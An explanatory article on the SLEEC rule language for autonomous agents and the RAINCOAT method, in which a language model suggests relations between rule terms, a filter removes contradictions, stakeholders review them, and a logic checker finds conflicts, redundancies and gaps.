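# How Feng, Cavalcanti and Co-authors Use Language Models to Check Ethical and Legal Rules for Autonomous Agents

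## The rules, the logic checker and the conflicts it misses

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that settles what a system must do before anyone builds it. A normative requirement keeps a system within social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural (SLEEC) norms. For example, one forbids a care robot to open the curtains while its user is undressed. The people who know which norms apply are mostly lawyers, ethicists, philosophers, psychologists and doctors, and the rules they write for one machine can contradict each other without anyone noticing. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to catch more of those contradictions. People write the rules in a small formal language. A language model then suggests how the terms in the rules are related, for example that two events can never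 happen at the same time. People review the suggestions, and a logic tool searches the rules for faults.

In the 2024 method, people write the rules, and the model does not judge whether they are right. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, gave models the larger job of reading clauses of an Australian telecoms consumer code and writing the logical rules. A mistake there changes the rule, as when an early prompt produced an obligation to close a customer's complaint where the code only permits it. If the model makes a mistake in the 2024 method, it adds a false link between two terms, which a reviewer can delete without changing the rules.

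The paper has twelve authors. Nick Feng, Lina Marsso, Yesugen Baatartogtokh, Reem Ayad, Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Hanne Bartels and Marsha Chechik worked at the University of Toronto, and Sinem Getir Yaman, Isobel Standen, Beverley Townsend, Ana Cavalcanti and Radu Calinescu at the University of York. The paper appeared on pages 129 to 141 of the proceedings of the 32nd IEEE Requirements Engineering conference, held in Reykjavik from 24 to 28 June 2024.

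Cavalcanti, a computer scientist, co-authored much of the work it builds on, including three papers. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out how to turn broad principles into practical rules. *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the SLEEC rule language and its first checking tool. A longer journal article, *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), gives the language an exact meaning in a process algebra, a mathematical notation for systems that interact over time.

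### Writing a rule

A norm usually starts out too general for a machine to follow. In the curtain example, the principle is that care should respect a user's privacy and autonomy. A robot cannot apply this directly, but it can accept a request, detect whether the user is undressed, and open the curtains. The 2022 method uses these capabilities to turn the principle into a rule that the robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should leave them shut.

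In the SLEEC language a close relative of that rule reads

`when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed`

The part after `when` is the trigger and the part after `then` is the response. Capitalized names are events, which happen at an instant, and lowercase names are measures, values the system can read at any time. A measure may be true or false, a number, or a step on a scale such as light, moderate and strong. `within` sets a deadline, and `unless` introduces a defeater, a clause that cancels or replaces what the rule requires.

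The running example in the 2024 paper is DAISY, an AI-supported system that takes patients through triage in a hospital emergency department. Its Rule16 requires an examination within 30 minutes of `MeetingUser`, unless the patient is stressed. A trigger may also carry a condition on measures:

`when MeetingUser and patientXReligion then not ExaminingPatient unless userDirectsOtherwise unless medicalEmergency`

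This is Rule19. It bars the examination of patients of a certain religion, and either defeater lifts the bar.

A defeater can also replace one duty with another. In one variant from Feng and colleagues, DAISY must examine the patient within 5 minutes, but if the patient is stressed, it must instead refrain from examining them for 2 minutes. `otherwise` sets what must happen after a missed deadline. Under `ExaminingPatient within 30 minutes otherwise VisitingPatient within 5 minutes`, a patient still unexamined after 30 minutes must get a visit within the next 5 minutes.

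When a rule has several defeaters, the last one that applies takes precedence. Getir Yaman and colleagues illustrate this with a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm when its camera starts. If a person is nearby, the drone must fly home instead. If the temperature is above 35 °C, neither duty holds, because the heat suggests a fire and the need to film then outweighs the bystander's privacy. The lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists who helped design the language preferred these chains of `unless` to the if-then-else form that programmers use, mainly because they found rules with several defeaters easier to read in this form.

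In the version of the language that the 2024 tool checks, a missing deadline means a time limit of zero, so the response is due at the same instant as the trigger. In the process-algebra version, a required event with no stated deadline may happen at any later time. With a limit of zero, Rule19 forbids an examination only at the instant of the meeting and permits one a minute later, which is probably narrower than its author intended.

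### Five faults in a rule set

Feng and colleagues use traces to define exactly when rules clash. A trace is a list of moments, each with a clock time, the events that occur then and the value of every measure. A duty to do *e* within *t*, starting at time *d*, holds if *e* occurs between *d* and *d* + *t*, and a ban on *e* for the same period holds if *e* does not occur in it. The behaviour a rule set allows is the set of all traces in which every rule holds. Five kinds of fault, called well-formedness issues in the papers, follow from these definitions.

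A rule has a *vacuous conflict* if its trigger can never occur without some rule being broken. Take three rules about events A, B and C:

- R1 is `when A then B within 5 hours`. Suppose A happens at hour 0; then B must happen by hour 5.
- R2 is `when B then C within 5 hours`. Since B comes no later than hour 5, C must come no later than hour 10.
- R3 is `when A then not C within 10 hours`. It rules out C from hour 0 to hour 10, which is all the time C had.

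No trace that contains A can satisfy all three rules, so R1 and R3 are vacuously conflicting. R2 is not, because B can happen in a trace without A.

A *situational conflict* arises only after a particular sequence of events. Without R1, R2 and R3 conflict if A happens at hour 1 and B at hour 2. R3 then bars C until hour 11, but R2 requires it by hour 7. If B happened at hour 7 instead, C would be due by hour 12, an hour after the ban ends, so both rules could be satisfied. A reader who compares R2 and R3 may well miss the conflict, since it arises only when the events happen in the wrong order and too close together.

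*Redundancy* means that the other rules already imply a rule, so that deleting it changes nothing.

The last two faults depend on purposes and concerns that stakeholders write down in addition to the rules. A *purpose* is something the system ought to be able to do, and a rule set is *over-restrictive* if no allowed trace achieves it. Suppose a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall and must leave the user within 15 minutes of that call. It must leave by minute 25, so it cannot stay with the user for the half hour its designers wanted. A *concern* is something that ought not to happen, and a rule set is *insufficient* if some allowed trace contains one. For example, the plain-English curtain rule forbids opening the curtains while the user is undressed. The formal version has only `unless underDressed`, which cancels the duty to open the curtains but does not forbid opening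 them, so a robot that opens them on an undressed user breaks no rule.

### Checks as satisfiability questions

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool that looks for these faults. This companion paper appeared a few months earlier at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). The tool first turns each rule into a formula of first-order logic in which every occurrence of an event is an object with a time attached. The curtain rule becomes: for every `OpenCurtainRequest` at a time *s* when `underDressed` is false, there is an `OpenCurtain` at some time *u* with *s* ≤ *u* ≤ *s* + 30. A solver then tries to find a trace that makes a set of formulas true together, using a different set for each fault.

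| Fault | Formulas given to the solver | Result that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict in rule *r* | all the rules, and "the trigger of *r* occurs" | no solution |
| Redundancy of *r* | "not *r*", and all the other rules | no solution |
| Over-restrictiveness | all the rules, and the purpose | no solution |
| Insufficiency | all the rules, and the concern | a solution |
| Situational conflict in *r* | a history that breaks no rule, after which *r* applies but its response is blocked | a solution |

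One example of redundancy comes from DAISY. Rule10 is `when MeetingUser then ExamineState`. Two other rules have the same effect in two steps. Rule10_01 is `when MeetingUser then IntentExaminePatient`, and Rule10_02 is `when IntentExaminePatient then ExamineState`. To test Rule10, the tool combines "not Rule10" with the other two rules. "Not Rule10" requires a moment at which `MeetingUser` occurs and `ExamineState` does not. But Rule10_01 requires `IntentExaminePatient` at that moment, and Rule10_02 then requires `ExamineState` as well. `ExamineState` would have to both occur and not occur, so the solver finds no solution and Rule10 is redundant. The redundancy involves all three rules, whereas the 2023 tool compared rules only in pairs.

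Such an implication can depend on deadlines. In another example from the ICSE paper by Feng and colleagues, a rule to open the curtains within 30 minutes is redundant because a chain of two other rules already requires opening them within 20 minutes. If the chain allowed 40 minutes instead, the 30-minute rule would no longer be redundant.

If there is no solution, the solver produces a proof, and the tool follows it back to the rules and highlights the clauses responsible. If there is one, the user gets the trace, which shows what went wrong and when.

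Situational conflicts are harder to check for than the rest. One exists if, after some history, every possible future breaks a rule, and checking for this does not reduce directly to a search for one trace. The tool instead searches for a blocked response, which is an event that is required within a certain window but forbidden throughout it. Every conflict it reports this way is real, but it misses those that arise without any response being blocked at the moment the rule applies. Finding no conflicts is therefore weaker evidence here than it is for vacuous conflicts or redundancies, where the check is exact.

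The ICSE study applied the tool to nine systems, including DAISY, a dressing robot, a drone that looks for tree disease and a system that monitors drivers' attention. Stakeholders, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist and several engineers, wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand before the tool checked them. The abstract reports 62 issues in the rules, but the itemised results add up to 68: 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 of insufficiency. Each situational conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 measures that described the environment, which helps to explain why the manual review missed them. The tool found no vacuous conflicts, which the study attributed to the manual review.

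### Terms without meaning

Another possible reason is that LEGOS-SLEEC assumes all the terms in the rules are independent. The solver ignores what the terms mean, so it would reason the same way if `OpenCurtain` were named `X17`. It can detect a conflict when one rule requires `OpenCurtain` and another forbids `OpenCurtain`, because the two labels match.

Feng and colleagues show the consequence with two rules:

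- `when BatteryLow then MuteNotifications`
- `when BatteryLow then SendUserWarning`

Neither rule has a deadline, so when the battery runs low both responses are due at that instant. A device that has just muted its notifications cannot also deliver a warning, but the solver cannot detect this conflict. It searches for a trace that satisfies both rules and finds one with a single moment at which `BatteryLow`, `MuteNotifications` and `SendUserWarning` all occur. Neither rule excludes that moment, so the pair passes as compatible.

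The conflict in this example depends on the convention about deadlines. If a missing deadline meant "at any later time", as it does in the process-algebra version, the device could keep both rules by sending the warning and then muting itself. The people who own the rules should decide whether the conflict lies in the norms or only in how someone wrote them down, but they can do so only if something brings the pair to their attention.

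The checker would also miss redundant rules when different names refer to the same event. DAISY's only users are patients, so `MeetingUser` and `MeetingPatient` name one event, but two identical duties, one under each name, would pass as separate rules. Missing information about how names relate can also cause false alarms. If the rules have one measure for a camera being on and another for its being off, the solver can construct a situation in which both are true and report a conflict that could never occur.

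In the battery case, the solver lacks only the premise that `MuteNotifications` and `SendUserWarning` never occur at the same instant. Once someone adds it, no trace containing `BatteryLow` can satisfy both rules, and each rule has a vacuous conflict. The stakeholders knew this premise but did not think to write it down. Feng and colleagues use a language model to supply premises of this kind.

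## Asking a language model how the terms are related

To find every missing premise by hand, someone would have to check the terms pair by pair. The 26 rules for DAISY use 45 events, which make 990 pairs, and 31 measures, which make another 465. Most of these pairs are unrelated. An ontology, a structured database of the concepts in a field, could supply some of the links that matter, but Feng and colleagues reject this option because building a suitable ontology takes a lot of work and money.

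They use a language model's general knowledge instead. Their program, LLM-San, prompts the model for relations between the terms and then removes answers that conflict with each other.

### Twelve capability relations

Feng and colleagues define twelve capability relations, which are stated links between terms in the rules. They chose the names with a philosopher and used everyday words where they could, so that stakeholders would understand them easily. In the table, A and B stand for events, p and q for conditions on measures, and t for a length of time.

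| Links | Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two events | `A hypernym B` | whenever A occurs, B occurs at the same moment | `DrinkWater hypernym DrinkLiquid` |
| | `A isContradictoryWith B` | A and B never occur at the same moment | `OpeningDoor isContradictoryWith ClosingDoor` |
| | `A happensBefore B` | every B has an earlier A | `ClosingDoor happensBefore LockingDoor` |
| | `A equal B` | A and B always occur together | `CallPatient equal CallClients`, if patients are the only clients |
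| Two measures | `p imply q` | whenever p is true, q is true | `doorOpened imply not doorLocked` |
| | `p mutuallyExclusive q` | p and q are never both true | `doorOpened mutuallyExclusive doorLocked` |
| | `p opposite q` | exactly one of p and q is true at any moment | `doorOpened opposite doorClosed` |
| | `p equal q` | p and q are always both true or both false | `patientConsented equal userConsented`, if patients are the only users |
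| An event and a measure | `p forbids A` | A cannot occur while p is true | `inWater forbids CarStartSpeeding` |
| | `A induces p` | p is true at the moment A occurs | `CollectConsent induces consentObtained` |
| | `when A then p until B` | p stays true from A until B | `when CollectConsent then consentObtained until ConsentWithdraw` |
| | `when A then p for t` | p stays true for a time t after A | `when LoginConfirmed then loggedIn for 10 minutes` |

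The `opposite` relation is stronger than `mutuallyExclusive`. A traffic light is never red and green at once, so measures for those two colours are mutually exclusive. But they are not opposite, because the light may be amber.

`isContradictoryWith` applies only to single moments. It stops a device from muting its notifications and sending a warning at the same instant, but the device may still send the warning a second later, when the user won't notice it either. Blocking warnings for as long as notifications are muted requires relations between events and measures, such as `when MuteNotifications then muted until UnmuteNotifications` and `muted forbids SendUserWarning`.

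Feng and colleagues leave relations of this kind to people, who they think should define them more carefully. They say LLM-San looks only for relations between two events or between two measures. But their results credit LLM-San with five `forbids` relations, which does not quite fit this description. Either the program proposed some of them, or people added them.

People can also state the other relations by hand, and two later publications from the same research group describe no step in which a model suggests them. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents an improved version of the logic checker built from four earlier components, which do not include LLM-San. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 paper, but its five-stage process uses a language model only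 to help people understand and repair faults.

One of their examples shows why such relations matter. A care robot must call for help when it finds a person on the floor, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never call for help for them. In the notation of the 2024 paper, the missing premise is `not userResponsive imply not humanAssents`. The premise is obvious once stated, but in the 2026 process a person has to think of it.

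### Two traps in the notation

In linguistics, a hypernym is the more general of two terms. Feng and colleagues took the word from databases such as WordNet, which records how the meanings of English words are related. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) gives maple as a hyponym of tree, so tree is the hypernym of maple. If `DrinkWater hypernym DrinkLiquid` is read the same way, drinking water is the more general act, which is backwards. The relation is correct only if it means "`DrinkWater` has the hypernym `DrinkLiquid`", and none of the other relations works like that. It is safer to ignore the name and read the relation as "implies". The name could also have misled the model, although the prompt defines it. In the tests, reviewers accepted no relation of this kind.

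More seriously, the main text defines `happensBefore` backwards, so that `A happensBefore B` means every A has an earlier B. `ClosingDoor happensBefore LockingDoor` would then mean that nobody can close a door without having locked it first. The example, the formal definition in the appendix and the question that LLM-San sends to the model all use the opposite order, in which every B has an earlier A. Two of the filter's inference rules are also valid only in that order. The mistake therefore seems confined to one sentence, but a stakeholder who followed that sentence would write every `happensBefore` relation backwards.

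### The prompt

The prompt has four parts:

- the grammar of the SLEEC language
- the list of events and measures
- a definition of each relation, with an example
- the format for the answer

For `happensBefore`, the model must decide for every pair of events whether an occurrence of the first always comes before every occurrence of the second. For example, `CreateForm happensBefore ShowForm` is correct because a form must exist before anyone can show it.

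These four parts don't include the rules or a description of the system, so the model has to infer the relationships mainly from the terms' names. Descriptive names are therefore very important, but they may not be enough. For example, `MeetingUser equal MeetingPatient` is right for DAISY but would be wrong for a hospital robot that also meets visitors.

The model returns its answers in JSON, a text format for structured data. Each entry lists the two events, a justification and a verdict of true or false, in that order. A language model produces text from left to right, so a verdict that comes last can depend on the justification before it. If the verdict came first, the model could make up a justification to fit it. Feng and colleagues say that putting the justification first seems to prevent this. They report no figures, but say that in their experiments models gave fewer conflicting answers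 to repeated questions and fewer illogical justifications with this order.

They refined the prompt on small examples, mainly to make the answers more consistent. At first they also asked the model how confident it was in each verdict. They dropped this because the scores looked artificial and changed from run to run, so a reviewer could not have used them to decide which relations to check first. The model also tended to interpret the relations too broadly and found too many, which the examples in the prompt are meant to counter.

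### The filter

The model can give contradictory answers. For example, it might return both `ClosingDoor happensBefore LockingDoor` and `ClosingDoor hypernym LockingDoor`. The second relation means that every closing is also a locking at the same moment. The first relation requires an earlier closing before that locking, but the earlier closing is also a locking, and so on without end. Both relations can therefore hold only if nobody ever closes the door.

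LLM-San finds such clashes with a fixed list of inference rules. They are all Horn rules, which have one or more premises and a single conclusion. Some of them derive a negative relation, that is, the denial of a relation:

- From `A isContradictoryWith B`, conclude not (`A hypernym B`).
- From `A happensBefore B`, conclude not (`A hypernym B`).
- From `A hypernym B`, conclude not (`A isContradictoryWith B`).

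Others derive a positive relation. For example, from `A hypernym B` and `B isContradictoryWith C`, conclude `A isContradictoryWith C`.

The filter starts with the model's first answers, both positive and negative, and repeats four steps:

1. It deletes every positive relation whose negation is also on the list.
2. It applies the negative rules until they produce nothing new. If a conclusion denies a relation on the list, the denial replaces the relation.
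3. It applies the positive rules. If the conclusion is already on the list, nothing changes. If the list contains its negation, the filter reverses one of the premises. If the list contains neither, the conclusion becomes a follow-up question.
4. It sends the follow-up questions to the model and adds the answers to the list.

In the example of the door, the second step removes the `hypernym` relation.

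The follow-up questions are necessary because when the model does not mention a relation, it may have rejected the relation or never considered it. One such question in the paper is whether `UserWantsToCook` happens before `BeforeCookingBegins`.

Negative relations always override positive ones, mainly for speed. The filter uses only positive relations as premises, so it has fewer conclusions to draw each time one is overridden. But a single mistaken "no" from the model can remove a correct relation.

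The process stops at a fixed point, when a whole round changes nothing and raises no new questions. It must eventually reach one because a finite list of terms allows only a finite number of relations, and each can change only from positive to negative, so at most once.

LLM-San then returns the relations from the model's first answer that are still on the list. It leaves out those that the model confirmed only in follow-up questions, since they normally follow from the rest. But if the filter reverses a premise after using it, one of them may no longer follow from the rest and would then be lost.

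### A worked trace

The following example is an illustration and does not come from the paper. It adds a third event, `SendTextAlert`, to the two in the battery rules. Suppose the model returns three relations:

- `SendTextAlert hypernym SendUserWarning`. This is true, because a text alert is a kind of warning.
- `SendUserWarning isContradictoryWith MuteNotifications`. This is true as well.
- `SendTextAlert hypernym MuteNotifications`. This is false.

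Together they would mean that the device can never send a text alert, because every alert would be both a warning and a muting. But any two of them are compatible, so logic alone cannot show which one is wrong.

Feng and colleagues work through a set of relations of the same form. They say the filter combines the first two and derives `SendTextAlert isContradictoryWith MuteNotifications`. This relation is not on the list, so it goes to the model as a question.

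If the model confirms it, the next round derives that `SendTextAlert` does not imply `MuteNotifications`. Because this contradicts the false relation, the filter drops that relation and keeps the two true ones.

If the model denies it, the resulting negative relation conflicts with what the two true relations imply. The filter must reverse one of them, and the paper does not specify which. If it reverses the link between text alerts and warnings, the checker will miss conflicts between rules that require an alert and rules that require muting. If it reverses the contradiction between warnings and muting, the checker will again miss the conflict in the battery rules, which was the reason for asking the model. This step does not change the false relation.

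The published example contains a mistake where the model confirms the contradiction. The last inference denies the third relation, but the paper deletes the first and returns the second and third. For the text alerts, this would remove a true relation and keep the false one. The set that the paper calls consistent contains both the third relation and its negation. The algorithm as defined would delete the third relation, so this looks like a slip in the write-up. The manuscript accepted for the conference has the same slip.

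The example also skips an inference rule, which is a more important omission. From `A hypernym B`, the filter concludes that A and B are not contradictory, and it applies such negative rules first. The false relation therefore immediately leads it to conclude that `SendTextAlert` does not contradict `MuteNotifications`. When the filter later derives the contradiction from the two true relations, it finds the negation already on the list and reverses one of the true relations without asking the model the follow-up question that might have saved it. If the released program follows the printed rules, one wrong answer is enough to remove a right one.

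### Consistent relations can still be false

The filter guarantees that its inference rules cannot derive both a relation and its negation from the relations it returns, but those relations may still be false. For example, it would keep the false relation that `OpenCurtain` contradicts `SendUserWarning` if the other relations on the list did not conflict with it. A sensible relation may also be false in some situations. `ClosingDoor happensBefore LockingDoor` is false for a robot that starts work when the door is already shut, because the robot can lock the door without closing it first.

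The guarantee of consistency covers only contradictions that the printed inference rules can derive. Suppose the model returned both `doorOpened imply doorLocked` and `doorOpened imply not doorLocked`. Together these mean that the door is never open. A person who saw both would notice the problem at once, but none of the printed rules derives a contradiction from them.

The filter is also not guaranteed to keep as many relations as possible. Feng and colleagues aim for a reasonably large list, since an empty one would be consistent but useless. LLM-San works greedily: it repairs each clash as it finds it and does not look for the repair that would save the most relations. Feng and colleagues justify this by citing *On the complexity of the maximum satisfiability problem for Horn formulas* (Jaumard and Simeone, 1987), which shows that satisfying as many Horn clauses as possible at once is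 NP-complete even under quite strong restrictions. They conclude that finding the largest consistent set is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Even a perfect search would not settle which relations are true. Any two of the three relations about text alerts form a largest consistent set, but only one of those pairs is correct.

This is why stakeholders review the relations that the filter keeps. They mark each one as correct or incorrect, and in the tests they rejected nearly half. Their review is less likely to restore a true relation that the filter dropped than to remove a false one that it kept. The review form lists only the relations that the filter kept, so someone would have to notice that a relation was missing and add it by hand.

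## Checking and repairing a rule set

Feng and colleagues built a four-stage process called RAINCOAT around LLM-San and the logic checker. Stakeholders write the rules, review the suggested relations, use LEGOS-SLEEC to check the rules and relations together, and repair the faults. They repeat the last two stages until the check finds nothing they need to fix.

### From principles to linked rules

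Stage I uses the 2022 method for turning broad principles into practical rules. Stakeholders match a list of the system's capabilities with the relevant principles. DAISY, the hospital triage system, has nine capabilities, including meeting a patient, collecting data and asking a clinician to intervene. Two of these, meeting a patient and explaining how the interaction will work, match the principles of autonomy and self-determination. The resulting rule is that DAISY should explain the procedure when it meets a patient, written in the SLEEC language as `when MeetingPatient then ExplainProtocols`.

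Matching may also show that the system lacks a capability. Privacy law can give patients a right to have their data erased, so stakeholders could ask the engineers to add `RemoveData`.

In Stage II, LLM-San suggested `MeetingUser equal MeetingPatient`, and the stakeholders accepted it. `MeetingPatient` triggers the new rule, while `MeetingUser` triggers Rule10, Rule13, Rule16 and Rule19. The relation requires the checker to fit all five rules into one meeting, where otherwise it could treat the two events as separate. Three of the rules have no deadline, so DAISY must explain the protocols, examine the patient's state and carry out `IdentifyDAISYTrust` at the instant of the meeting. If any two of these actions exclude each other, the checker can now find the conflict.

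### Why the checks run in a fixed order

In Stage III, LEGOS-SLEEC looks for vacuous conflicts first, then situational conflicts, then insufficiency and over-restrictiveness, and finally redundancy. The order matters because an unrepaired conflict can distort the later checks. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with two rules:

- R1 is `when A then B`.
- R2 is `when A then not B within 10 minutes`.

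R1 requires B at the instant of A and R2 forbids it, so no allowed trace contains A.

A search for situational conflicts would report R1 a second time, because every history that triggers R1 leads to the same clash. This is a nuisance, but the effect on the search for insufficiency is more serious. Suppose the stakeholders are concerned that A might occur while some condition X holds. The checker finds no allowed trace in which this happens, because A never occurs in any allowed trace, so the rules appear to prevent the harm. Once someone repairs the conflict, the harm may become possible. Conversely, any purpose that involves A appears to be blocked, so stakeholders might loosen rules that had nothing wrong with them.

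The redundancy check can also go wrong. For example, a third rule, R3, might be `when A then C`. To test it, the solver looks for a trace that breaks R3 but obeys R1 and R2. A trace can break R3 only if it contains A, and no trace containing A obeys both R1 and R2. The solver therefore finds no such trace, and the checker reports R3 as redundant. If a stakeholder deleted R3 and later repaired R1, the duty to do C when A occurs would be lost.

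Redundancy also comes last because it is the least serious fault. Stakeholders must resolve all the others, but they may keep a redundant rule on purpose. For example, a lawyer might want a separate rule for a legal duty even if other rules already imply it.

### A repair for DAISY

Suppose the accepted relations include `MeetingUser isContradictoryWith ExamineState`. Rule10, `when MeetingUser then ExamineState`, then has a vacuous conflict, because it requires both events at the same instant. The checker highlights Rule10 and the relation as the causes. In Stage IV, Feng and colleagues repair the rule by adding a delay:

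`when MeetingUser then ExamineState within 10 minutes`

DAISY can now meet the patient first and examine their state a few minutes later.

The relation could also be wrong. A robot with a camera might assess a patient while greeting them. In that case the stakeholders should delete the relation, and the delay would needlessly weaken a correct rule. The checker can't show which repair is right, since either one removes the conflict.

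After a repair, the stakeholders return to Stage III to check that they have not introduced new faults. Two examples, which do not come from the paper, show why. The first uses Rule10_01 and Rule10_02, the two rules that made Rule10 redundant earlier. If both are in the rule set, DAISY must still examine the patient's state at the instant of the meeting, whatever the new deadline in Rule10. The conflict remains until someone also adds a delay to one of those two rules.

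In the second example, a stakeholder extends Rule19's ban on examining patients of a certain religion from the instant of the meeting to 30 minutes. This creates a situational conflict with Rule16, which requires an examination within 30 minutes unless the patient is stressed. If a calm patient of that religion arrives when there is no emergency and the user has not directed otherwise, DAISY must examine the patient within 30 minutes but must also not examine them during that time.

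### When a delay hides the problem

The same kind of delay can also make the battery rules compatible without solving the problem behind them. The following analysis is again an illustration and does not come from Feng and colleagues. Suppose the stakeholders have accepted that `MuteNotifications` contradicts `SendUserWarning`, and repair the conflict by giving the warning more time:

- `when BatteryLow then MuteNotifications`
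- `when BatteryLow then SendUserWarning within 10 minutes`

The solver can now mute the device at minute 0 and send the warning at minute 5. This trace satisfies both rules and the relation, so the conflict disappears. But the device is still muted at minute 5, so the user will probably miss the warning.

To rule out this trace, the checker also needs the two relations given earlier for blocking warnings while the device is muted:

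- `when MuteNotifications then muted until UnmuteNotifications`
- `muted forbids SendUserWarning`

The rules still pass the conflict checks, because the solver can add an `UnmuteNotifications` at minute 4. But if the battery runs low, every allowed trace must now contain an `UnmuteNotifications` before the warning, although no rule requires one.

Stakeholders can make this dependence visible by writing down a purpose. They might want the device to be able to stay silent for ten minutes after the battery runs low, for example at night:

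`exists BatteryLow while not UnmuteNotifications within 10 minutes`

The checker finds no allowed trace when it has the two relations, so it reports that the rules are over-restrictive. It would report no fault without them. If the stakeholders wrote the same wish as a rule that forbids unmuting for ten minutes, the checker would report a vacuous conflict.

Delaying the muting would be better. The device could send the warning immediately and mute itself within the next ten minutes, so it would not have to unmute unless it was already muted. If the checker has only the relation between the two events, it accepts both repairs and gives no reason to prefer the delay.

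People have to supply both extra relations, because each links a measure with events. They must first add `muted` and `UnmuteNotifications` to the definitions, since the battery rules contain neither term.

RAINCOAT does not prompt anyone to do this after the repair. Stakeholders return to Stage II only if they have changed the definitions. A new deadline changes a rule but no definition, so they go back to Stage III, where the rules pass. Reviewers could catch such cases by checking, after each new delay, whether the effects of the first response last long enough to interfere with the second.

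### Using a language model to suggest repairs

The 2024 method leaves all repairs to people, though Feng and colleagues list semi-automatic suggestions as future work. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents SLEEC-LLM, which uses a language model to explain faults and suggest fixes. SLEEC-LLM works with the older checker based on process algebra.

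That checker reports a conflict as a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the clash. In one example, a robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a user's fall, but another rule forbids the call for two minutes if the emergency level is low. The counterexample lists the fall, the emergency level and then a series of `tock`s, each marking one unit of time. It does not show which rules clash or how to resolve the conflict.

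Unlike LLM-San, SLEEC-LLM gives the model the rules and a plain-English description of the system, along with the counterexample and the rules' formal meaning. The model returns the names of the two conflicting rules, a scenario in which they clash, the type of error and two suggested repairs, which may add, combine, change or remove rules. The answer format puts the type of error and each suggestion before their justifications, although putting the justification first seemed to make LLM-San's answers more reliable.

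Kleijwegt and colleagues tested the tool with two small groups of experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology. Each group had 25 minutes to repair a rule set containing four deliberate faults. One group used the tool on rules for ALMI, a home-care robot, and the other used it on rules for ASPEN, a forest-monitoring drone. The groups then swapped systems and worked without the tool.

| System | Help from SLEEC-LLM | Faults fixed | Time | Submissions to the checker |
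|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | no | 2 of 4 | ran out at 25 minutes | 6 |
| ASPEN | no | 2 of 4 | ran out at 25 minutes | 8 |
| ALMI | yes | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| ASPEN | yes | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |

They report savings of 63% in both time and submissions, apparently per fault fixed. The groups fixed four faults in 50 minutes without the tool (12.5 minutes each) and eight in 37.5 minutes with it (about 4.7 minutes each), a 62.5% reduction in time per fault. The same calculation for submissions gives 64%. Total time fell by only 25%, and total submissions by 29%.

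The difference in faults fixed is large, but it comes from only two groups. Both groups used the tool first, so when they later worked without it, practice could have helped them or tiredness could have slowed them. Participants found the explanations and suggestions helpful and said they felt more confident, but they ran into syntax errors in the suggested rules.

The study also counted how many submissions it took to free the rule set of conflicts, but it reports no measure of whether the repaired rules still expressed the original norms. This gap is serious because removing a rule is a permitted suggestion and can always end a conflict between two rules. In the example of the fall, someone could drop either the duty to call or the ban on calling, and the checker would accept either change. A well-formed rule that expresses the wrong norm is more dangerous than a syntax error, because the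 checker can reject a rule it cannot parse, but the wrong norm is much harder to notice.

### Later tools without LLM-San

The improved LEGOS-SLEEC of 2025 is a full editor for writing and checking rules, and it does not include LLM-San. Its four earlier components translate the rules into logic, set up the checks, search for traces and analyse the proofs. Kolyakov and colleagues cite the 2024 paper only as the source of a method for combining these components.

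Eight stakeholders who had used the earlier version complained that it did not point out typing mistakes or undefined terms, and that its diagnoses listed the value of every measure at every moment. The new editor therefore completes terms automatically and flags errors. For a situational conflict, it shows only the measures that appear in the triggers or defeaters of the conflicting rules.

A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor tried both versions. All four repaired situational conflicts and cases of insufficiency faster with the new one, partly because of the automatic completion. For insufficiency, the editor also lists rules that involve the same events as the concern. The list was helpful when it contained three rules but less so when it contained nine. The editor did not yet suggest repairs, but Kolyakov and colleagues planned to add this next.

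The abstract of a 2026 tutorial on the SLEEC method also does not mention LLM-San, or language models at all, although an abstract could easily omit one step of a longer method. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) covers writing rules, checking them and verifying designs against them, with a dressing robot as the example. Eight presenters, including Cavalcanti, were scheduled to give the tutorial in two 90-minute parts on 18 May at FM 2026, a formal methods conference in Tokyo (FM 2026, 2026).

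### A repair that needs a new term

In March 2026, Calinescu and colleagues published a five-stage process. The first two stages cover the system's capabilities and the writing of rules, the third covers both checking and repair, and the last two cover building the system and verifying that it follows the rules. The process has no separate stage for relations.

Their main example is ALMI's rule about a person on the floor, which stops the robot from calling for help if the person is unconscious. Its first part is `when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`, and this defeater follows:

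`unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`

The repair changes the condition to `(not humanAssents) and userResponsive`, so that a refusal counts only if the person can respond. It also requires a new capability, such as the robot asking whether the person is okay and checking for an answer.

LLM-San could not have proposed `userResponsive`, because it relates only terms that are already in the definitions. Without that term, stakeholders could not even write the relevant purpose in the formal language:

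`exists HumanOnFloor and not userResponsive while CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`

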